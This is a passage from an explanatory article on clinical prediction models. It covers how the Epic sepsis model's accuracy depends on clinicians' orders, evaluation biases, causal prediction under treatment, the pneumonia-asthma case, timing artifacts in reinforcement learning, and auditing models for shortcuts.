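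In 84.8% of the septic hospitalizations, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, and a quarter of these orders came more than 11 hours before. An ordinary evaluation counts every score until the patient meets the criteria, so it includes many scores from after doctors had begun to act.

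For each hospitalization, Kamran and colleagues took the model's highest score before a cut-off time, which determines whether an alert would have gone off by then. They calculated the AUROC from these scores, then repeated the calculation with earlier and earlier cut-offs.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
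| Before the criteria and any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first figure is a poor measure of prediction because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis and were being treated. The second is close to the 0.63 of the earlier Michigan evaluation. The third is slightly worse than guessing. The positive predictive value of 5% is also about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random, since 4.9% of them had sepsis. These figures imply that the model flagged roughly a fifth of the patients with sepsis and roughly a fifth of those without it.

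The researchers also used each type of order as a cut-off separately.

| Scores counted until the criteria or the first order for | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fluids | 0.61 |
| Antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Blood culture | 0.53 |
| Lactate or blood culture | 0.49 |

The cut-off for fluids removed few scores, because fewer than a third of the septic patients had an order for them and the median order came four minutes after the patient met the criteria. The tiny fall for fluids therefore doesn't show that the model makes no use of them.

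The researchers were more interested that the fall was larger for tests than for treatments. Doctors often order a blood culture because they strongly suspect sepsis, so the researchers inferred that the model was benefiting from that judgment. They acknowledged that doctors also tend to order tests earlier than treatments, which makes prediction harder for any model.

### How much of the fall comes from treatment?

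The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 has at least two possible causes. The model may have lost the orders it relied on, or it may simply have had less data. The median septic patient's record contained 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues tried to separate these causes in two ways. They first divided the septic patients into five groups by how many orders their records held at the first sign of treatment. In every group, the model did worse when judged on its predictions before that point than on its predictions before the patient met the sepsis criteria, although the gap was smaller for patients with fuller records. This is only a partial control, because within each group the model still had more data available before the later cut-off.

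Their second check was a comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders. It was also a penalized logistic regression, but its inputs were vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits.

| | Before the criteria | Before any order | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Comparison model | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The comparison model didn't use orders as inputs, yet its AUROC still fell by 0.09 with the earlier cut-off. On the simplest reading, the earlier cut-off also accounts for 0.09 of the Epic model's fall, and reliance on clinicians' actions accounts for the remaining 0.06.

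That split is rough. The Epic model also used laboratory values, which take time to arrive, so an early cut-off may have hurt its performance more for reasons unrelated to anyone's suspicions. Some of the comparison model's nursing scores may also have reflected a nurse's worry, so that model may not have been entirely free of traces of suspicion either.

### A bias in the highest score

An AUROC of 0.47 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.48) is odd, because a model with no predictive information should get 0.5. The most likely reason for the lower value is that the method gives septic patients fewer chances to get a high score.

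Suppose a program generates random scores, one for each patient with sepsis and three for each patient without it. If only each patient's highest score counts, a patient with sepsis will outscore a patient without it one time in four, so the program's AUROC is 0.25.

In the Michigan data, the median septic patient met the criteria after 5 hours, while the median patient without sepsis stayed 86 hours. At three scores an hour, that is about 15 scores for the septic patient and 258 for the other. Kamran and colleagues describe no earlier cut-off for patients without sepsis, whose scores apparently counted until discharge. Successive scores for one patient are similar, so the effect is much weaker than with random numbers, but it still pushes the AUROC in the same direction. Moving the cut-off earlier for septic patients increases the imbalance, which could partly explain why the comparison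 model's score fell too.

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) measured this bias with a different model, a neural network trained on American intensive care data and tested on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The study assigned each patient without sepsis an artificial cut-off, copied from the time a randomly chosen septic patient fell ill. This matching raised the AUROC for highest scores by 0.08 in the Berlin data and 0.04 in the American data.

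A correction of that size would raise the Epic model's 0.47 to between 0.51 and 0.55, which is still weak, though nobody has done the calculation for the Michigan patients. The sensitivity of 20% needs no correction because it depends only on septic patients, and it is close to what Schertz and colleagues found in North Carolina with a threshold of 8. Both results suggest that the first version rarely warned doctors before they acted. It is much less certain how much of that failure comes from the model having learned from doctors' actions.

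### A trial in which the alerts helped

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, reports the best evidence in favor of the first version, a randomized trial of nearly 600 patients. The trial ran from August to December 2019 in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system that serves many uninsured patients. Doctors and pharmacists received the model's alerts for half of the patients, while the software recorded the alerts for the other half without showing them to anyone.

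ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over the following four weeks, the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 days for the other group. In MetroHealth's announcement, Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, criticized other studies for testing the score in isolation when hospitals use it as part of a team's response.

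These results are compatible with the Michigan ones. An alert can speed up treatment even if the doctor already suspects sepsis, by reminding a busy team or by prompting a pharmacist to prepare the drug. The trial compared patients with and without the whole package of model, alert and pharmacist, so it can't show whether the model identified sepsis before clinicians did. An alert triggered by a simple rule, such as SIRS or an order for a blood culture, might have worked just as well.

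The setting may also have suited the model. Emergency departments treat everything from sprained ankles to septic shock, and ranking such a mixture of patients is easier than ranking a ward full of sick people. Another study found the same tendency across nine hospitals, where the model's first version did worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

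Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues describe another in which the odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital were 44% lower after an alert was introduced. The second study compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and began recording milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if care had not improved.

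### The second version

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. It uses many small decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis rather than billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients' data. Dutta and colleagues report that its inputs still include medications and procedures, but they don't specify whether the medications include antibiotics.

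Health care organizations have switched to the second version gradually. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first, according to Epic's figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each retrained it locally. They evaluated its predictions both before patients met the sepsis criteria and before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

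| Health system | AUROC before the criteria | AUROC before any order | Median warning before the first order | Septic patients left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 20% |

The drops of 0.01 to 0.03 are far smaller than the first version's drop of 0.15. The second version also did better than the first on the same patients at all four systems, so some of the improvement came from the redesign.

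The last column shows a serious limitation, however. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, the model had no usable score for three in ten septic patients before they met the criteria for sepsis.

The warning times also need careful interpretation. They cover only the 60% of septic patients whom the model flagged at the threshold used. If a patient's score is high from admission because of another illness and sepsis follows, that counts as a long warning time.

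One also can't compare 0.80 directly with the earlier 0.47, because Kamran and colleagues studied hospitalized patients, while the newer study included everyone who visited the emergency department. When Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and very few of those patients had sepsis, so much of the overall score came from ranking patients who needed admission above those who didn't.

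Dutta and colleagues also repeated the analysis introduced by Kamran and colleagues, and concluded that performance did not fall significantly before treatment. This result was almost inevitable for their main definition of sepsis, because they dated onset to the first qualifying culture or antibiotic. Excluding scores from after a culture or antibiotic order therefore removed almost nothing, and the 0.89 was already based almost entirely on scores from before those orders. Clinicians in this study never saw the model's output, so its alerts can't have prompted the orders, whereas they might have in the study by Wong and colleagues.

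The lactate order was a real test because it could come before the onset. In this test, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but a measure of how many alarms are correct rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Together, these changes suggest that the analysis had shifted to a sicker group of patients, perhaps those who had a lactate test. If so, the fall in AUROC may be due more to the change in patients than to the model's dependence on lactate orders.

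Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of the model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86. When they used hourly scores to predict sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. They did not score predictions before treatment, but their results affect how to read the other studies.

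Using each patient's highest score probably biased the results in the model's favor here. Most patients without sepsis went home within hours, so they had little time to reach a high score, whereas such patients in the earlier Michigan data had stayed for days. When the researchers simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals often do to spare staff from repeated alerts, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, because an early false alarm could mute a later, correct one.

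### Labels that come later than treatment

The second version of the model was trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and a measurable decline in organ function. Researchers usually identify a suspected infection from a culture together with antibiotics. Doctors don't wait for a patient to meet all of these criteria before they start treatment.

Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, gave 153 clinicians at three medical centers written descriptions of eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria (confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). The study used only eight cases, and clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner in a survey about it than on a busy ward. Still, on these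 figures, a model that predicted Sepsis-3 perfectly three hours ahead would have recommended antibiotics four hours later than the clinicians did.

The gap also lets a model learn from treatment. If a doctor starts antibiotics at noon and the patient meets the definition of sepsis at seven in the evening, a developer who uses all data from before onset will include seven hours of treatment. Checking the timestamps would not reveal the problem, because every input comes from before onset.

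Dating the onset to the first culture or antibiotic, as Dutta and colleagues did, closes most of this gap. It doesn't help with patients whose sepsis nobody recognized. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their definition includes only people who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. Their evaluation would therefore have counted a correct alert for an unrecognized case as a false alarm.

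## When is a past treatment a legitimate predictor?

An antibiotic order reveals the diagnosis to a model that is supposed to detect sepsis, but it is a legitimate predictor of whether a patient with sepsis will survive, because antibiotics improve the patient's chances. The causal diagram for the survival forecast has an additional arrow, from the treatment to the outcome.

A prescription for the same drug can be a legitimate predictor in one model but not in another. In the Maine hypertension model, a lisinopril prescription could reveal that a doctor had already found high blood pressure, the condition the model was meant to predict. The prescription is more legitimate in a model that forecasts heart attacks, because it shows that the patient has had high blood pressure, which raises the risk, and is taking something for it, which lowers the risk. A single weight on the drug combines the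 two effects. That does no harm when estimating how many people will have heart attacks, but it can mislead a doctor deciding whether a patient should stop taking the drug.

### Risk under usual care and risk without treatment

Let X be the information available about a patient at the prediction time, and let Y be the outcome, which is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the share of patients with the same X who died after whatever treatment their doctors gave them.

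A prediction under intervention estimates E[Y^a | X], where Y^a is the outcome the patient would have if someone set the treatment to a (1 for giving it, 0 for withholding it). Every patient has both a Y^1 and a Y^0, but the records show only one. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who wants to know their risk of heart disease with statins, with a healthier lifestyle, or with no changes, none of which an ordinary model estimates.

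Suppose 20% of patients with the same X would die without treatment. Doctors treat 80% of these patients, and treatment halves the risk, so the observed risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%, or 12%. A second group of patients, with a different X, has an untreated risk of 12%, and doctors treat none of them.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if nobody is treated | 20% | 12% |
| Share treated | 80% | 0% |
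| Observed risk | 12% | 12% |
| Risk if everybody is treated | 10% | 6% |

A model that ignores treatment predicts a 12% risk for both groups, which is correct as long as doctors keep treating patients as before. But if the hospital uses the model to treat only patients with a predicted risk above 15%, neither group qualifies. Deaths in the first group would then rise from 120 to 200, while deaths in the second would stay at 120. Using the model this way would lead to 80 extra deaths, even though its predictions were accurate for past patients.

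### Learning the untreated risk from records

The patients who went untreated can be used to estimate the untreated risk only if they resemble the others. Suppose the first group consists of 500 mild and 500 severe cases, which doctors can tell apart at the bedside. Without treatment, 5% of the mild cases and 35% of the severe ones would die, which still averages 20%. Doctors still treat 800 of the 1,000 patients, but they favor the severe cases.

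| | Patients | Deaths | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, untreated | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| Mild, treated | 320 | 8 | 2.5% |
| Severe, untreated | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Severe, treated | 480 | 84 | 17.5% |

Of the 200 untreated patients, 16 (8%) died, compared with 92 (11.5%) of the 800 treated patients. The treatment halves everyone's risk but appears harmful because severity, a confounder, affects both the treatment and the outcome.

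If the records include severity, an analyst can correct for it by taking the untreated risk at each level of severity and weighting it by how common that level is in the whole group. This gives 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35%, or 20%. In symbols, with A for the treatment received and L for the confounders,

E[Y^a | X] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L = l] × P(L = l | X), summed over the values l of L.

The formula is valid only under several assumptions, which *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) states for a single treatment. One of these, exchangeability, means that among patients with the same recorded information, the outcomes of those who received a treatment are representative of how the whole group would have fared with it. This assumption fails if the records leave out severity. The records alone can't confirm that it holds, because they can't be used to check for a confounder they don't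 include.

Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. In the example, the 35% figure comes from only 20 people. One more death among them would have raised it to 40%, and the estimate for the whole group from 20% to 22.5%. If doctors had treated every severe case, the records would contain no information about untreated severe cases.

Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is the one that would have followed if someone had assigned the same treatment deliberately. This requires a well-defined treatment, but "antibiotics" may cover both the right drug within an hour and the wrong one a day later. It also requires that one patient's treatment not affect another patient's outcome, an assumption that fails for vaccines.

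When treatment can change over time, exchangeability has to hold at every treatment decision, given the patient's recorded history up to then. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) presents a neural network for this kind of problem and acknowledges that the network does not guarantee any of these assumptions.

A randomized trial makes exchangeability much easier to defend, because treatment is assigned at random. But most trials are too small to estimate effects for many different kinds of patients, and they often exclude patients whom hospitals routinely treat. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) identifies two ways to address this. Developers can take the treatment effect from trials and add it to a model built on records, or they can estimate everything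 from records. The review found only 13 suitable papers from before 2020, ten of which relied on records alone. It describes methods for checking such predictions as still at an early stage.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known case of a forecast distorted by treatment comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method, which produced rules that people could read, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

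Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there was so effective. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home might have sent home the people whom intensive care had been saving.

The team chose logistic regression for the planned trial. It had learned the same pattern about asthma as the neural networks, but they could correct the asthma weight by hand. They also knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody would notice.

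Caruana and colleagues later found some. Using data from the same project, they trained a more readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. Of the 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.9%) had died. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It again assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Patients who had not had a blood urea test got a lower risk too, which is another example of a missing test being used as a predictor.

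None of the model's 46 inputs recorded a treatment, so removing treatment traces from the inputs would not have prevented the asthma rule. The rule arose because treatment had affected the outcomes, which is a different problem from the drain or the billing code.

The explanation is less certain than most retellings suggest. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, writes that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real and that intensive care was a likely reason. People with asthma may also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. The difference matters when deciding whether to send someone home. A patient who came in early might be less ill that day regardless of where they were treated, but a patient who survived because of intensive care would not be safe at home. Without data on treatment, nobody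 can say how much each factor contributes, so any corrected weight for asthma has to come from expert judgment. The asthma rule harmed no one in this project because the team never used the networks on real patients.

### Three common ways of handling treatment

Most developers have some data on treatment and have to decide what to do with it. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) examines three common choices and argues that none generally gives the risk a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to treat.

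One option is to include treatment as an input, which lets a user change "yes" to "no" and see the new risk. But in the invented group with mild and severe cases, a model without data on severity would estimate the untreated risk at 8%, when it is really 20%.

Something similar happens with PREDICT, a model built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, takes blood pressure medication and has a systolic pressure of 120, it predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. For an otherwise identical woman who doesn't take the medication, it predicts 8%. Van Geloven and colleagues think the difference is most likely due to confounding by earlier high blood pressure, which the model did not include. Another possible reason is that a pressure of 120 means something different in a person on medication, whose pressure would probably be higher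 without it. Under either explanation, the higher predicted risk is not a reason for the woman to stop taking the medication.

Other inputs can also hide part of a treatment's effect. The same paper counts lifestyle as a kind of treatment and discusses a model of death from covid-19, built on the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, in which current smokers had a lower risk than nonsmokers. But the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so that input accounted for some of the harm from smoking. Nonsmokers with lung disease are also more likely to have another cause for it, such as a genetic predisposition, which may itself make covid-19 more dangerous. Smokers with the same disease then look safer by comparison. The model's developers had warned against interpreting it causally, but policymakers in France nearly left smokers out of measures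 to protect vulnerable people.

How people enter a dataset can also produce a false association. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a covid-19 app that attracts people who rarely exercise and people who have symptoms. Among its users, those who exercise a lot would more often have joined because of symptoms, so exercise would appear to increase the risk of infection.

Building the model only on untreated patients, or only on treated ones, doesn't remove the confounding. In the invented group, the untreated patients still have a risk of 8%, because most of the severe cases are missing from the data. Excluding patients who start treatment later adds another bias. Someone who starts in the sixth month must have survived until then, so excluding these patients removes survivors and makes the untreated risk look too high.

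Models built only on treated patients have the opposite gap. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had been on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such a model may show which patients do badly on ECMO, but those patients might do even worse without it.

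The remaining choice is to ignore treatment. In the invented group, this gives a risk of 10.8%, since 108 of the 1,000 patients died. This is the risk under the care patients received at the time. It can't guide a decision to give less care, as the asthma case shows, and it doesn't show whether more care would help. It is also often unclear what the usual care was.

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers first name the treatment decision a model is meant to support, then estimate the risk under each option. Developers need data on confounders and on when each patient started and stopped treatment to do this. Van Geloven and colleagues also want reporting guidelines for prediction studies to require developers to state how treatment enters the predicted risk. As a final test, they propose a randomized trial that compares patients' outcomes in hospitals with and without the model.

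### Treatment that begins after the prediction

Even if nobody is on treatment at the time of prediction, some patients will start it before the outcome occurs. *Invited Commentary* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) calls this treatment drop-in. It affects QRISK3, a model that British doctors use to estimate a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Official guidance suggests considering statins when the risk is above 10%. The people in the development data weren't taking statins at the start, but some began later, and the model doesn't account for this. Someone with an untreated risk of 11% might get a score of 9% because similar people in the data later took statins.

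*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four things that "risk" can then mean. Suppose 100 people are waiting for a liver transplant. Over the next year, 10 die while waiting, 60 receive a transplant and 30 are still waiting at the end. Of the 60 who receive a transplant, 6 die later that year. T is the time of death, V the time of the transplant and h the end of the year.

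| Risk | In symbols | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with or without a transplant | P(T ≤ h \| X) | 16% |
| Death or transplant, whichever comes first | P(min(T, V) ≤ h \| X) | 70% |
| Death before a transplant | P(T ≤ h, T < V \| X) | 10% |
| Death if nobody received a transplant | P(T^(v=∞) ≤ h \| X) | Unknown |

Only the last of these can guide a decision about starting treatment, but unlike the others, it can't be counted directly. It depends on what would have happened to the 60 people if they had kept waiting, so estimating it requires the assumptions of exchangeability, positivity and consistency. The other three depend on how often and how soon doctors treat, and become inaccurate if that changes.

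A common shortcut is to stop following patients once they receive treatment and then apply a standard survival method. In studies of liver transplants, this overestimated the number of people who actually died on the waiting list. The method is meant to estimate deaths in a world without transplants, where more people would die waiting. Researchers who treat the choice of method as a technical detail can therefore answer a different question from the one they asked.

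### Using past treatment and still predicting the effect of a change

A model that makes repeated predictions for the same person can also count a treatment's benefit twice. Suppose a blood pressure drug lowers someone's cardiovascular risk from 10% to 8%, entirely by lowering their systolic pressure from 140 to 130. A developer takes this effect from trials and builds it into a model that also uses blood pressure. At the next visit, the lower pressure alone reduces the estimate to 8%. The model then subtracts another fifth because the person is taking the drug, giving 6.4%.

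Sperrin and colleagues avoid this double counting by continuing to use the pressure measured before treatment. The estimate then stays at 8%, though this assumes that the person's pressure would not have changed without treatment.

They also propose a two-part model that comes close to a general answer about when past treatment is a legitimate predictor. The first part is an ordinary forecast for a person's first visit. It may use the drugs the person already takes as predictors, since these can stand in for things the records don't contain, such as years of high blood pressure. The second part uses effects with a causal basis to estimate what would happen if the person's treatment or risk factors changed.

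The researchers tested their models on the records of 4 million people in the United Kingdom. A version in which all the relevant effects had fixed causal values gave predicted risks that differed from the observed ones by about half a percentage point on average. The two-part model reduced this to about a tenth of a point. But the researchers compared the predictions with what happened under the care people actually received, so the results don't show that the predictions for other treatments are right. That depends on the causal effects and the diagram the researchers assumed.

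### When an ordinary forecast is enough

Some forecasts don't have to support a treatment decision. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care should use the asthma pattern, because people with asthma will keep receiving the care that lowers their risk. Van Geloven and colleagues also accept ordinary models for planning care and offering patients psychological support.

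The ordinary forecast is also the better one for a hospital planning its capacity. If the outcome in the first invented group is transfer to intensive care instead of death, the hospital should expect 120 transfers per 1,000 patients. The untreated risk would lead it to prepare for 200, which is too many because most of these patients will be treated. Past treatments are legitimate inputs to this forecast if they were in the record by the prediction time and doctors keep prescribing in much the same way.

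There is also a practical argument for using ordinary models in treatment decisions. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) accept that if a trial is cheap and ethical, developers may build an ordinary model and test whether patients do better when doctors use it. The trial measures the consequences directly, so the model doesn't need a causal interpretation. But they expect many accurate models to fail such trials, and they recommend predictions under intervention where a trial would be costly or impractical.

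### Models that recommend a treatment

Some models also recommend what to do. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from the rewards that follow its actions. Experimenting on patients would be dangerous, so researchers usually train these programs on old records. The program learns from a series of steps, each describing the patient's state, the treatment the doctor chose and what happened next.

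Patient records are irregular in time, so researchers often divide them into fixed intervals, commonly four hours in studies of sepsis. Dividing them this way can put the effect of a treatment into the state that is supposed to come before it. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls from 80 in the morning to 60 at 1 p.m. A doctor starts a drug to raise it, and by 3 p.m. it is 76. The average from noon to 4 p.m. is 68. If this average describes the state in which the doctor chose the drug, it already includes the recovery that the drug produced, and a program learning from it is using a trace of the treatment to choose the treatment.

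The usual fix is to use the state from the previous interval. In the example, this makes it look as if the doctor gave the drug at a pressure of 80 and the drug lowered it to 68, when the reading of 68 actually prompted the treatment.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured this reversal of cause and effect in intensive care patients receiving insulin. It occurred in more than 70% of cases in which a blood sugar reading and the insulin adjustment that followed it fell within the same interval, and longer intervals made the problem worse.

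Several programs were trained on data from a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients. With the original timing, the two reinforcement learning methods did better than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. With four-hour intervals, every program did worse than that clinician, and performance was up to 60% lower than with the original timing. A standard evaluation on the four-hour data overestimated the programs' performance by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

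The simulation can't show how large the effect would be in a hospital, because its decision times were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. Four-hour intervals also average away dangerous highs and lows, so the reversal is only one possible reason for the poor results. But the misleading evaluation is a concern for the whole field. Of 50 studies Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had altered the timing of their data, and 45 had evaluated their policies only on past records.

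Shorter steps may help. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that policies with one- or two-hour steps did best overall, although the results varied with the training setup. But shorter steps don't remove confounding. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, which studied steroid treatment in 24-hour steps, says that its policy should be used to generate hypotheses and is not a causal treatment rule. Its data may not fully capture factors such as doctors' judgment and their decisions about antibiotics.

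Another approach is to ask experts which treatment each patient needed. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, studied 2,480 hospital stays in which a patient on an ordinary ward seriously deteriorated. Reviewers read each file and recorded which treatments were lifesaving. The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict ten of these treatments when an early warning score first became high. They used 1,858 stays from three health systems for training and 622 from a fourth for testing.

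The models' inputs excluded treatments to prevent label leakage. The models were also scored separately on patients who had not received the treatment in question during the previous 48 hours. The table shows the average AUROC across models for six of the treatments.

| Treatment | Patients who needed it | Already treated | AUROC, all | AUROC, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs for abnormal heart rhythm | 111 | 85 | 0.866 | 0.822 |
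| Transfusion | 60 | 18 | 0.823 | 0.818 |
| Antibiotics and similar drugs | 300 | 202 | 0.788 | 0.761 |
| Steroids | 29 | 14 | 0.733 | 0.770 |
| Drugs to support blood pressure | 49 | 4 | 0.669 | 0.666 |
| Anticoagulants | 36 | 23 | 0.660 | 0.585 |

The average AUROC fell for eight of the ten treatments, but by more than 0.05 only for anticoagulants. The small fall for blood pressure drugs means little, since almost nobody had received them yet. The average AUROC rose for steroids, and the researchers attribute this to chance.

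Pulick and colleagues suggest that the models did worst on anticoagulants because heparin, a common one, changes the result of a clotting test that was among the inputs. The models could then identify patients already taking it. This is plausible, but the three most important inputs in one of their main models were changes in heart rate and temperature, not the clotting test. Only 13 untreated patients needed an anticoagulant, so the size of the fall in performance is very uncertain. Patients whom doctors had not yet treated may also have been harder to diagnose.

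The result is encouraging for models that exclude treatments from their inputs. It doesn't settle whether they rank untreated patients correctly against treated ones, because the second score leaves out all patients who had received the treatment, whether or not they needed it. The labels are also limited, because reviewers could read what happened after the warning, including how patients responded to treatment, and nearly all patients had received the treatment the reviewers chose. The models therefore predict what experts would approve of in hindsight, not how a patient would fare with and without the treatment.

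### When alerts change the data

Once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, it changes the outcomes the model was built to predict. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 20% of a group of patients would die without treatment. Its alerts lead doctors to treat all of them, and 10% die. Anyone comparing the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains an ordinary model on the new data, the predicted risk falls to 10%. If the alert threshold is 15%, these patients no longer trigger alerts. Doctors who have come to rely on the alerts may then stop treating such patients, and their risk would return to 20%.

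Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumor is growing. It correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner. Doctors conclude that these patients won't live long enough to benefit from radiotherapy and stop offering it to them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so without it these patients die even sooner. The model still looks accurate because it predicted that they would die sooner.

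The model's accuracy falls in the first example even though patients benefit, and stays high in the second even though they are harmed. A hospital that monitors only accuracy therefore can't tell whether patients are benefiting or being harmed. Both examples are constructed, and neither paper measures the effect in a hospital.

A sepsis model's alerts can affect the label as well as the outcome. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, a patient whose organs are failing for another reason may meet the definition of sepsis and be recorded as a case. The false alarm then counts as a correct one, and a new model trained on those records will learn to repeat it. This could affect the second version of the Epic model at any hospital that retrained it on data influenced by the first version's alerts.

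Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give some groups of clinicians access to a model and withhold it from others. Such a trial measures whether the model helps and also produces records from patients whose care the model's alerts did not directly influence. The MetroHealth trial similarly hid the alerts for half of its patients. The alerts could still affect those patients' records indirectly, since doctors who receive alerts about some patients may start to look for sepsis in others.

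## How can one find out whether a model depends on treatment?

A model can perform well on an ordinary test set whether or not it relies on drains or drug orders. An auditor who suspects a particular trace can mark it in the data and compare the model's results for patients with and without it, or alter it and see whether the model's score changes. An auditor who doesn't know what to suspect has to start from the model's errors.

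### Marking the trace by hand

The most direct method is to have people label whether each test case shows the trace, then calculate performance separately for cases with and without it, as the drain studies did. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion, because it adds missing subgroups to the list of labels. They also tried it on a hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. The model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

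Schema completion finds only the traces somebody thought to mark, so it can miss those left by a new treatment. It is also slow, so researchers are tempted to automate it. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* trained a network to mark drains on CheXpert films. The network's AUROC was only 0.84 on 60 test films, so the researchers discarded every film on which it wasn't confident.

Once the labels exist, the choice of negatives matters, as the drain studies showed. *DDxBasis* (2026) uses a comparison that avoids this problem. For drains, this would mean calculating one AUROC for pneumothorax patients with a drain against negatives without one, and another for pneumothorax patients without a drain against negatives with one. Reliance on drains raises the first AUROC and lowers the second. In the invented archive, the rule based only on drains would have AUROCs of 1.00 and 0, the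 largest possible gap.

The study itself looked at how X-rays were taken. The gap was 0.225 for the view from which the film was taken and 0.046 for rotation of the film, just below the threshold for reliance of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance. When they filled in the black corners of rotated films, the gap stayed about the same, at 0.051, so the classifier wasn't using the corners and something else about those films affected its ranking. A gap for drains could likewise come from something that accompanies them, such as a larger pneumothorax.

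### Starting from the errors

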